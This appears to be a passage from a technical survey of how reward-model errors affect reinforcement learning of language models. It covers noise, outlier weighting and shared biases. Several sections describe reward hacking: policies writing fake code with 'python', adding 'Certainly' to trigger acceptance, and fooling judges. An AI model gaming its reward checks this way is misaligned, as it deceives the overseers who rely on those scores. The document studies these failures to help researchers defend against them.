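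where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Both rise with $s$, so a larger gap makes the sign more certain.

Now suppose the reward model also makes a gross error on 1% of responses, with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. The table compares the two cases for $\tau = 1$.

| Score above the mean | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors only: expected quality | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
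| Ordinary errors only: chance of above-average quality | 76% | 92% | 99.8% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| With 1% gross errors: expected quality | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| With 1% gross errors: chance of above-average quality | 76% | 92% | 97% | 57% | 54% |
| With 1% gross errors: chance that the score contains one | 0.2% | 0.4% | 7% | 91% | ~100% |

Gross errors hardly matter up to a score of 4. At about 5.2, a gross error and an ordinary one are equally likely explanations for the score. At 6, a gross error is almost ten times as likely, and the expected quality is lower than at a score of 1. Making gross errors a hundred times rarer moves the point where the two are equally likely only to 6.8, because truly excellent responses become rare quickly as quality rises.

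Neither side's rule matches these numbers. If there are only ordinary errors, expected quality is proportional to the deviation, which Dr. GRPO uses as its advantage. This is the case most favourable to outlier weighting, but it still doesn't justify W-MPO's exponentially growing weights. If there are also gross errors, expected quality rises, peaks and then drops almost to zero. A bounded map levels off at its maximum, so it still gives the most extreme scores too much weight.

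### Heavy tails and dependent errors

Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Their conclusions about the KL penalty carry over to a simpler form of optimisation that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold. If errors are independent with tails as light as a normal distribution's, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the kept responses grows without bound as the threshold rises. If errors have heavy tails and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected quality falls back to the average of all responses. The gross errors in the table are not heavy-tailed in this strict sense, but they have a similar effect over the range shown.

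El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error decides how optimising a measure affects the true goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for that goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

If errors depend on quality, the tail of the error distribution is not enough to tell whether an extreme score is a signal or an error. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal curve, responses with a quality between −1 and 1 get normally distributed errors, and all other responses get accurate scores. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses that the reward model has overrated. As the score threshold rises, the expected quality of the responses that pass it approaches 1, the top of the mediocre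 range, because the better mediocre responses need a smaller error to pass. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly state that it falls to 0, but with either limit, expected quality stops growing even though no error is heavy-tailed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes another case of dependence, in which true quality falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 short texts by a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to see which kind of tail reward models have. The scores looked roughly normal. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found none that scored more than about 1.9 points above Llama's average. This is some evidence against enormous errors, but an error that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear only once or twice in a sample of 16,000. The texts also came from a model that had not been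 trained against Starling. Dependence between error and quality could also explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall during training.

### Accuracy and the size of the gap

Recent measurements mostly support the claim that larger score gaps are more trustworthy. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 186,000 examples of users' reactions to chatbot responses. On the benchmark RM-Bench, the models chose the better of two responses more accurately when the score gap was larger. *CAMEL* (2026) similarly reports that the accuracy of a judge model, which picks one of two responses, rose sharply with the gap between the log-probabilities of its two possible verdicts.

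A reward model's confidence may be less closely related to its accuracy on some tasks. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) compares the two on RewardBench 2, where each model picks the best of four responses. The paper suggests that confidence is less informative in mathematics and in following precise instructions, because one small slip can make an otherwise excellent response wrong. A reward model that responds to overall quality would give such a response a high score.

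A reward model can also order a pair wrongly when the score gap is large. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, the Bradley–Terry model's average gap on the pairs it ordered wrongly was 3.8. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size implies an error rate of only 2%.

These benchmarks are poor tests of the most extreme scores. In the table above, ordinary and gross errors give nearly the same results up to a score of 4, so a rise in accuracy across common gap sizes is consistent with either. The WildReward models can't produce huge outliers because their scores lie between 1 and 4.

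### Dropping the middle scores

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, measured how reliable reward-model scores were at different levels. They generated ten responses to each of 164 programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, grouped responses with similar scores, and calculated the share of correct programs in each group. Over ten repetitions, this share varied little at high and low scores but more in the middle. Two other programming benchmarks and two sets of mathematics problems showed the same pattern.

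A perfectly calibrated reward model would produce much the same variation, so the variation does not by itself show that the reward model is worse for middling scores. The share of correct answers in a sample varies most when about half of them are correct. With 50 responses per group, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 7 percentage points when half are correct and 3 points when 95% are. A middling score leaves it uncertain whether a program works, but that uncertainty can accurately reflect the evidence.

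Zhang and colleagues' method, PF-PPO, ranks several responses to each prompt by score and trains with PPO on a selection of them. To decide which to select, they calculate $R^2$, here the share of the variation in average correctness that a straight-line fit to the scores explains. The table shows $R^2$ before reinforcement learning and the percentage of problems that the trained policies solved.

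| Responses used | $R^2$ | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.886 | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| Best and worst | 0.952 | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |
| Best half the time, otherwise a random other | 0.922 | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| Best only | 0.454 | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |

The differences in $R^2$ are weak evidence about reliability, because keeping both ends of a range raises $R^2$ and keeping only one end lowers it, even when scores are equally reliable at every level. For example, if such scores are normally distributed with an $R^2$ of 0.50, keeping the best and worst of each group of five raises it to 0.64, and keeping only the best lowers it to 0.31. The real figures follow the same pattern.

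Filtering also brought only modest improvements over using all responses, with about four more problems solved on HumanEval and between one and five more on LeetCode. Choosing a random response instead of the worst one did about as well, although a random choice often brings middling responses back in. "Best only" probably did poorly because it lacked bad examples to contrast with the good ones, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, and not because the high scores were unreliable.

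One of their variants is close to a test of outlier weighting. It samples responses in proportion to $|r|^k$, where the score $r$ lies between −1 and 1, so a larger $k$ favours extreme scores more. As $k$ rose from 1 to 3, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 81.9% on HumanEval and from 74.2% to 76.5% on MBPP. Training on all responses without weights gave 75.0% on MBPP and either 80.2% or 80.8% on HumanEval (the paper reports both figures). Weighting extremes may help slightly when scores are bounded, but this test doesn't show what would happen with a score like the 10 in group C.

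Filtering also helped when the scores contained no such noise. Zhang and colleagues compared PF-PPO with ordinary PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, using either a learned reward model or an exact check of the final answer.

| Source of rewards | Ape210K | CMATH |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 84.1 → 86.2 | 92.3 → 95.1 |
| Exact check | 82.1 → 83.8 | 90.8 → 91.2 |

An exact check produces no unreliable mid-range scores to filter out, so noise removal can't explain the gains in the second row. They may arise because PF-PPO draws several responses per prompt, whereas ordinary PPO draws only one. The gains are larger with the learned reward model, so removing noise may also help there.

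### Great responses and merely good ones

A high score can reliably indicate that a response is better than average without showing that it is the best of several good ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) measured accuracy separately for stronger and weaker responses. It scored them with rubrics, lists of yes-or-no criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt, and also used GPT-4.1 as the judge of true quality. The rubrics picked the better response in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as wrong, and good responses often tie because they meet the same criteria, so the 40.3% does not mean the rubrics did worse than guessing.

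Revising the rubrics to separate four pairs of excellent responses raised accuracy among the stronger responses to 49.2%. Policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse. The decline came much later with rubrics revised using diverse excellent responses.

*Chasing the Tail* gives a formula that shows why scoring errors among the best responses matter so much. The formula assumes that the reward model may misorder responses but always gives equally good ones the same score. As the KL penalty weakens toward zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. In that limit, a reward model that reverses the order of the best fifth of responses leaves the policy at the 80th percentile of true quality, while one that reverses only the worst fifth does no harm.

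This supports a bounded map, which gives the top responses in a group nearly equal advantages and so loses little if the reward model can't distinguish between them. This is not evidence of gross errors, because the formula does not allow for a single bad response with an inflated score.

Extreme scores deserve more trust when a program computes them. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gives extra weight to rare high scores and tests this on tasks such as finding objects in images, navigating mazes and speeding up code. Its training rule is equivalent to a mixture of rules, each for improving the best of $k$ attempts, which makes sense only if the highest-scoring attempt is usually the best one.

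### Sampling more responses

Larger groups of responses are more likely to include a gross error. With the 1% error rate from the first table, about 0.3% of responses have a gross error that lifts their score above 5.2. At least one such response appears in 2% of groups of eight, 9% of groups of 32 and 70% of groups of 400. A reward model's top scores can therefore be trustworthy in small groups but misleading in large ones.

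Even bell-shaped errors can cause trouble in large groups. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study what happens when a developer samples $n$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal curves with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ scores lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above its mean. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one after about $n^\star$ answers, where

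$$\log n^\star = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

If correct answers score 1.5 points higher on average than incorrect ones, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for incorrect ones, sampling more than about 90 answers makes the final choice worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this effect the winner's curse and defines a threshold beyond which more optimisation lowers true reward.

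Yano and colleagues applied six reward models to 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so drawing more samples can make the top-scoring answer more likely to be wrong. Estimating $n^\star$ from the scores and stopping there improved accuracy in the cases where more sampling was harmful.

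When groups are small, training on pairs works best with the extreme scores. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) generated four images per prompt and trained an image model with DPO. Pairs with the largest score gap gave the best results, pairs with the smallest gap gave the worst, and the results from using all pairs fell in between.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt. As they sampled more responses per prompt, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2% with five responses to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

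The next experiment varied which responses formed the pair. The table shows the win rates with 400 responses per prompt, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each prompt's scores.

| Preferred response | Rejected: lowest | $\mu - 2\sigma$ | $\mu - \sigma$ | $\mu$ | $\mu + \sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 42.0 | 49.1 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 39.4 | 50.7 | 48.4 | 46.8 | 35.2 |

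The problem is at the bottom of the range. Replacing the lowest-scoring response with one at $\mu - 2\sigma$ gained 7 to 11 points, whereas replacing the highest-scoring one changed little. The top score out of 400 was evidently not wrong often enough to spoil training. With the highest-scoring response as the preferred one, using an average response as the rejected one worked almost as well as using one at $\mu - 2\sigma$, which Xiao and colleagues emphasise as the best choice.

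These results do not show why the lowest-scoring response is a poor choice. The reward model may have underrated it, or it may be so obviously bad that the policy learns little from avoiding it. Xiao and colleagues did not measure its true quality. They attribute the problem to overfitting, partly because the training loss was lowest for these pairs, and argue that a very large score gap leaves little to learn from the pair. But plain DPO ignores the size of that gap, and *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) notes that every pair starts with the same weight when the policy starts out identical to the reference model.

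That paper's data fit the idea that the rejected responses are too bad. Raising the minimum rating gap from one to five mostly selected worse rejected responses. Their average rating fell from 3.70 to 0.92, while that of the preferred responses stayed between 5.8 and 6.0.

As a practical solution, Xiao and colleagues take the preferred response from the full sample and the rejected one from five responses picked at random. With this rule, win rates generally improved as the sample grew to 200 responses, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate fell slightly after 100.

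### Drift during training

As training changes the policy, its responses become less like those in the reward model's training data, and gross errors may become more common. If their rate in the first table rose from 1% to 10%, the chance that a score of 4 contained a gross error would rise from 7% to 44%. A limit on extreme scores that suits the start of training may therefore be too loose later.

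*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same kind of failure as Gao and colleagues' example of overlong answers, where a spurious part of the reward stops predicting quality on new responses. The paper gives a simple case in which training then lowers the share of acceptable responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a related warning that accuracy on a fixed benchmark may be misleading, because during training the reward model scores only the current policy's responses, which may differ greatly from the benchmark's.

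Zhang, Shen and colleagues measured drift by score level most directly, calculating $R^2$ before, midway through and after a standard PPO run. It was 0.952, 0.956 and 0.946 for the best and worst responses, and 0.886, 0.907 and 0.876 for all responses. The reward model's reliability therefore barely changed in this run, but $R^2$ averages over many responses, so a few gross errors would hardly affect it. In Ono and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the proxy's agreement with the gold model fell towards chance.

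### What each side must concede

Outlier weighting relies on large score gaps being trustworthy, but the evidence for that comes mainly from ordinary gaps, bounded scores and small groups. This evidence supports giving responses with scores far from the middle more influence than those near it, which signed deviations already do, but not weights that grow faster than the deviation. With many samples, the lowest-scoring response can also provide a poor training signal even if its score is right.

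Nobody has shown how often gross errors occur within ordinary training groups, which weakens the case for robust methods. Li and colleagues added the errors artificially, and the tests of real reward models found roughly normal scores and useful top-scoring responses. A tight limit therefore discards differences that are usually informative to protect against errors of unknown frequency.

An experiment could measure how often extreme scores are errors by having people or a stronger model judge responses with scores at every distance from their group's mean, at several points during training and for several group sizes. If true quality keeps rising with the score, outliers should keep their influence on the policy update. If quality starts to fall beyond some distance from the mean, that distance is where to limit their influence.

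## Random error or shared bias?

Averaging several reward models, weighting scores by their reliability and correcting for a known error rate all work best when errors are independent, because independent errors tend to cancel. A bias towards long or flattering answers does not cancel, because the reward model repeats it across prompts and other reward models may share it. Researchers disagree about whether random error or shared bias does more damage in practice.

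### How the two kinds of error add up

Suppose that half of the policy's responses are long and that length makes no difference to quality. The reward model adds a bonus $b$ to every long response, and an independent random error with standard deviation $\tau$ to every score. Across $N$ responses, scoring errors alone make the long ones appear better than the short ones by

$$b \pm \frac{2\tau}{\sqrt N},$$

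where the second term is the typical size of the random part. With $b = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, the random part is 0.06 after one update on 1,024 responses, more than half the size of the bias. After 100 such updates it has shrunk to 0.006, while the bias is still 0.1.

The bias also has a stronger effect at first as the policy produces more long responses. Let $p = \sigma(\theta)$ be the share of long responses. The bias adds $bp$ to the average score, so it pushes $\theta$ up in proportion to the derivative, $b\,p(1-p)$. This push is about $0.01b$ when 1% of responses are long and $0.25b$, about 25 times as strong, when half are. Training can therefore seem unaffected for a long time and then change quickly. If the bias instead rewarded every extra paragraph, the bonus would keep growing even after all the responses had become long.

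Rules that use only a group's scores cannot distinguish a bonus for length from real quality, and GRPO magnifies this bonus in near-ties. If four of eight equally good responses are long and the scores contain no other error, GRPO gives the long ones an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1, however small the bonus is. With a bonus of 0.1, Dr. GRPO gives them +0.05 and −0.05. This error favours length every time, whereas random errors in near-ties favour different features on different prompts.

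### Randomly reversed marks

The PPO experiment mentioned earlier is the best-known evidence that random errors do little harm. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the marks of all the policy's answers to a random share of them. With 40% of the questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to within 4 points of the peak it reached with correct marks. Training collapsed at 50%, where the marks carry no information.

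Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why a policy can learn from such marks. Reversing every mark in a group changes the sign of every GRPO advantage. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A_i + p(-A_i) = (1-2p)A_i .$$

At $p = 0.4$, a fifth of the original push remains, still in the right direction. In a batch of 128 questions, the groups with correct marks outnumber the reversed ones about 99% of the time.

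Rad, Filom and colleagues reach a more general result in *Rate or Fate?* (2026). When errors are independent, the sign of $J$ alone determines whether the policy shifts towards correct or wrong answers, where $J$ is the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. $J$ is the same as $\gamma$ in the correction formulas. As long as $J$ is positive, independent errors slow learning without reversing it, although with a KL penalty they can also lower the final accuracy.

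Plesner and colleagues tested reversed groups on MBPP with Qwen3-8B, using three to six runs per setting. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the average result by less than 1 point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2. The 95% interval at 20% extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss is possible.

Lv and colleagues expected reversing marks on single responses to do even less harm than reversing all the marks for a question. The MBPP results suggest the opposite, since reversing 10% of individual marks did more harm than reversing 10% of whole groups, though most settings had only one or two runs. This is likely because reversing a single mark can make a wrong answer look like the only success in its group, and GRPO gives lone successes very large advantages. By contrast, reversing every mark in a group of wrong answers leaves every advantage at zero.

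Reversing whole groups is therefore a mild test. It is also unrealistic for reward models, because a model would have to rank the responses in exactly the wrong order to produce the same error. A reward model also normally repeats its mistakes, but Plesner and colleagues drew the reversals afresh each time a problem came up, so a problem with reversed marks on one pass usually had correct marks on the next.

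Lv and colleagues also trained policies on open-ended requests, using learned reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 200 prompts. The policy trained with the 85% model led the one trained with the 75% model by 4 percentage points (wins minus losses), and the one trained with the 65% model by about 25. With 200 prompts, the standard error of such a lead can reach 7 points, so the effect of dropping from 85% to 75% accuracy is unclear. The 65% model's scores were also much more tightly clustered, which could explain part of the larger gap.

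### Wrong labels that stay wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that random reversals are a poor model of automatic checkers' errors because the checkers are usually deterministic. They studied wrong reference answers instead. In an earlier experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had lost less than 5% on MATH-500 when trained on labels that were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked these labels and removed 16.4% of them, mostly because they were correct. Training on the remaining labels gave an accuracy 9.0 points below training on correct ones, which was no better than rewarding every response that put its final answer in a box.

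Human errors were harmful too. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset of database queries and corrected mistakes in 62% of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected versions.

The wrong mathematics labels were answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced, so training rewarded the policy for repeating its own mistakes. These errors are closer to a shared bias than to random noise, and methods designed for independent errors did not help. With half the labels wrong, the best of five modified training methods scored about the same as plain GRPO and more than 3 points below GRPO trained on correct labels.

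Tolerance of wrong labels also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used the most common wrong answer among 96 responses as the wrong label for each problem. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the labels were wrong, whereas Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems.

Qwen may have seen some of the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards clearly improved its performance, but random or wrong rewards brought at most small, unstable gains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) gives the broader explanation that models tolerate bad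 rewards on tasks they can already do well. On either account, results from Qwen on MATH-500 probably overstate how much noise other policies can tolerate. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The clearest comparison of random and systematic errors is in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026). They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on sums of decimal numbers and introduced one kind of error at a time into an otherwise exact checker. The table includes two final accuracies that Gupta and Joshi quote. For comparison, the final accuracy with accurate marks was 85.6%.

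| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, usually to a similar level |
| Correct answers rejected if written in English | Much slower learning |
| Wrong answers accepted if close to the right one | Stalled below the level with accurate marks |
| Any response accepted if it contains "Certainly" | Stalled at 64.3% |
| Any response accepted if it contains "python" | Collapsed to 0.6% |

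Wrongly rejected answers did limited damage because the policy could learn to avoid them, as Qwen did by answering in Chinese. Wrongly accepted answers were more dangerous. The policy triggered the "python" error by writing imitation computer code followed by a made-up result, and stopped working out the sums. It could trigger the "Certainly" error by adding that word to the start of a normal solution, so accuracy only stalled once almost every response earned the full reward.

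Egashira and colleagues capture this difference with a trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that accurate marks would give to responses containing the trigger. When this average is negative, training tends to collapse if the trigger is common at the start. If the trigger is rare, the accurate marks discourage it and it usually disappears.

The checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of final performance. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer caused fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse final results, especially for OLMo.

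Lv and colleagues' own study contains a similar case. They rewarded the policy for using phrases such as "First, I need to" and did not check its answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2%, which they take as evidence that good reasoning habits matter more than correct rewards. Accuracy then declined because the policy kept reconsidering its work until it reached its output limit before giving an answer.

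Model-based judges can cause such declines without any planted errors. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge that predicted their results. The policy's true score peaked at 0.70 and then fell to 0.65 while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.87, compared with 0.90 for real tests. Each result comes from a single run, but the smaller judge did far more harm than reversing 30% of the groups at random.

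Policies do not exploit every bias. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. The policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 training steps but never exploited the other two. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines wrong programs that the standard MBPP tests accept. These persistent errors raised the training reward, but Gupta and Joshi report that the errors barely changed accuracy on new problems and did not become more common in 800 steps.

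### How much error do reward models share?

Gao and colleagues' 2022 scaling laws were early evidence that systematic errors matter, because small random errors alone would not have made the gold score fall.

A simple formula shows how much shared errors weaken an ensemble. If the errors of its $k$ models have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

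$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent models would. This number never exceeds $1/\rho$, however many models the ensemble has.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures this correlation for nine language models that classified about 1,000 items. It averaged 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of the mistakes on those items were the same wrong verdict. The judges chose categories rather than scoring responses, so the correlation may differ for reward models. If the members of an ensemble are trained on identical comparisons, their errors could well be more correlated.

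Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that reward-model ensembles reduce reward hacking but that their members can fail in the same way. Hahami and colleagues report that Eisenstein's group also found that using the lowest score can work worse than averaging if the ensemble is small or its members' errors are correlated. Methods that treat disagreement as a warning also miss shared errors, because the members agree on the wrong score.

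Another measurement suggests that style can account for a large part of a policy's apparent progress. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. After GRPO training against this model, 43% of the policy's gain in score disappeared when the researchers rephrased its responses.

### Scoring every response twice

STAR-GRPO, which Tian and colleagues introduced in September 2026, looks for unsupported scores by scoring each response in two ways. One score is the proxy, and the other is an *anchor* from a second evaluator, or from the same reward model reading the response in another form. If the proxy exceeds the anchor by more than a set margin, the response gets less weight:

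$$w_i = \exp\big(-\lambda \max(0,\, S_i - c)\big),$$

where $S_i$ is the standardised gap between the two scores, $c$ is the margin and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weight falls. With the settings in one experiment, a response keeps its full weight up to a gap of 0.16. A gap of 0.2 reduces the weight to 0.49 and a gap of 0.3 to 0.07. A response that the proxy underrates keeps its full weight.

These weights affect the group's centre and the batch's shared scale, and they also shrink each response's own advantage. The method then multiplies all the advantages in a group by the group's average weight. It skips the reward update for a group if the total weight is too low or if one response holds nearly all of it. For example, if all 16 responses in a group have a gap of 0.3, their total weight is 1.1, below the minimum of 2. Relative weights alone would not detect this case, because they would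 be the same for 16 equally doubtful responses as for 16 equally reliable ones.

Tian and colleagues first tested a loophole. The training code passed the policy's token IDs directly to a reward model with a different vocabulary, so the reward model in effect scored a different text. GRPO raised this faulty score from −1.9 to 9.6 while the responses grew to the maximum length. STAR-GRPO, which trained on the score of the correctly converted text and used the faulty score only to set the weights, raised the correct score by 1.8 points.

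Most of the protection apparently came from switching to the correct score. Ordinary GRPO trained on that score gained 3.2 points, more than STAR-GRPO, and its responses averaged 372 tokens late in training instead of 1,881. Each method had only one run, and the two averaged the loss over tokens differently. STAR-GRPO's average weight also never fell below 0.98, so this experiment gives little evidence that the weighting helps.

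The second experiment is more relevant to learned biases. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the proxy score by checking each response against a list of criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied the anchor without the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, judged the final responses against the same kind of list.

| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
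|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Criteria credited only by the proxy | 24.6% | 22.0% |

STAR-GRPO scored lower on the proxy but higher with the independent judge, as we would expect if it reduced reward hacking. However, it also had information from a second judge during training. Training on the average of the two scores would have used the same information, and without that comparison it is unclear whether the weighting itself helped.

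Tian and colleagues also prove that no test based on the gap between two scores can detect an error that is the same in both, because such an error does not change the gap. For example, if GPT-4o-mini and Gemini overrate long answers to the same extent, those answers keep their full weight.

### What injected noise and gold models can test

Tests with injected noise measure how well a training rule averages out errors that the policy cannot predict. The random reversals do not depend on what a response contains, so the policy cannot learn to exploit them. A method can do well in such a test and still fail with a reward model that gives flattering responses higher scores.

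Tests against a gold model let the policy exploit the proxy's errors, but they record an improvement when the gold model shares the exploited bias. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict. The policies' outputs also fooled the gold judge and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. Checking the results with an unrelated judge, as Ono and colleagues did for SignCert-PO, helps only to the extent that its biases differ. The criteria can also be wrong. In another study in the survey, policies were trained with a strong judge and a list of medical criteria, but other judges without the list preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

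Planting a known bias avoids part of this problem. A researcher could take the gold model's scores, add a fixed bonus for length, and train on the result. The original gold scores would not include the bonus, though they might have other faults, and the researcher could directly measure whether responses grew longer. Egashira and colleagues did something similar with exact answers, and Dr. GRPO gave much the same results as their main training method. Rank-based, bounded and reliability-weighted rules still need such a test, along with human judgements of the final responses to look for other biases.
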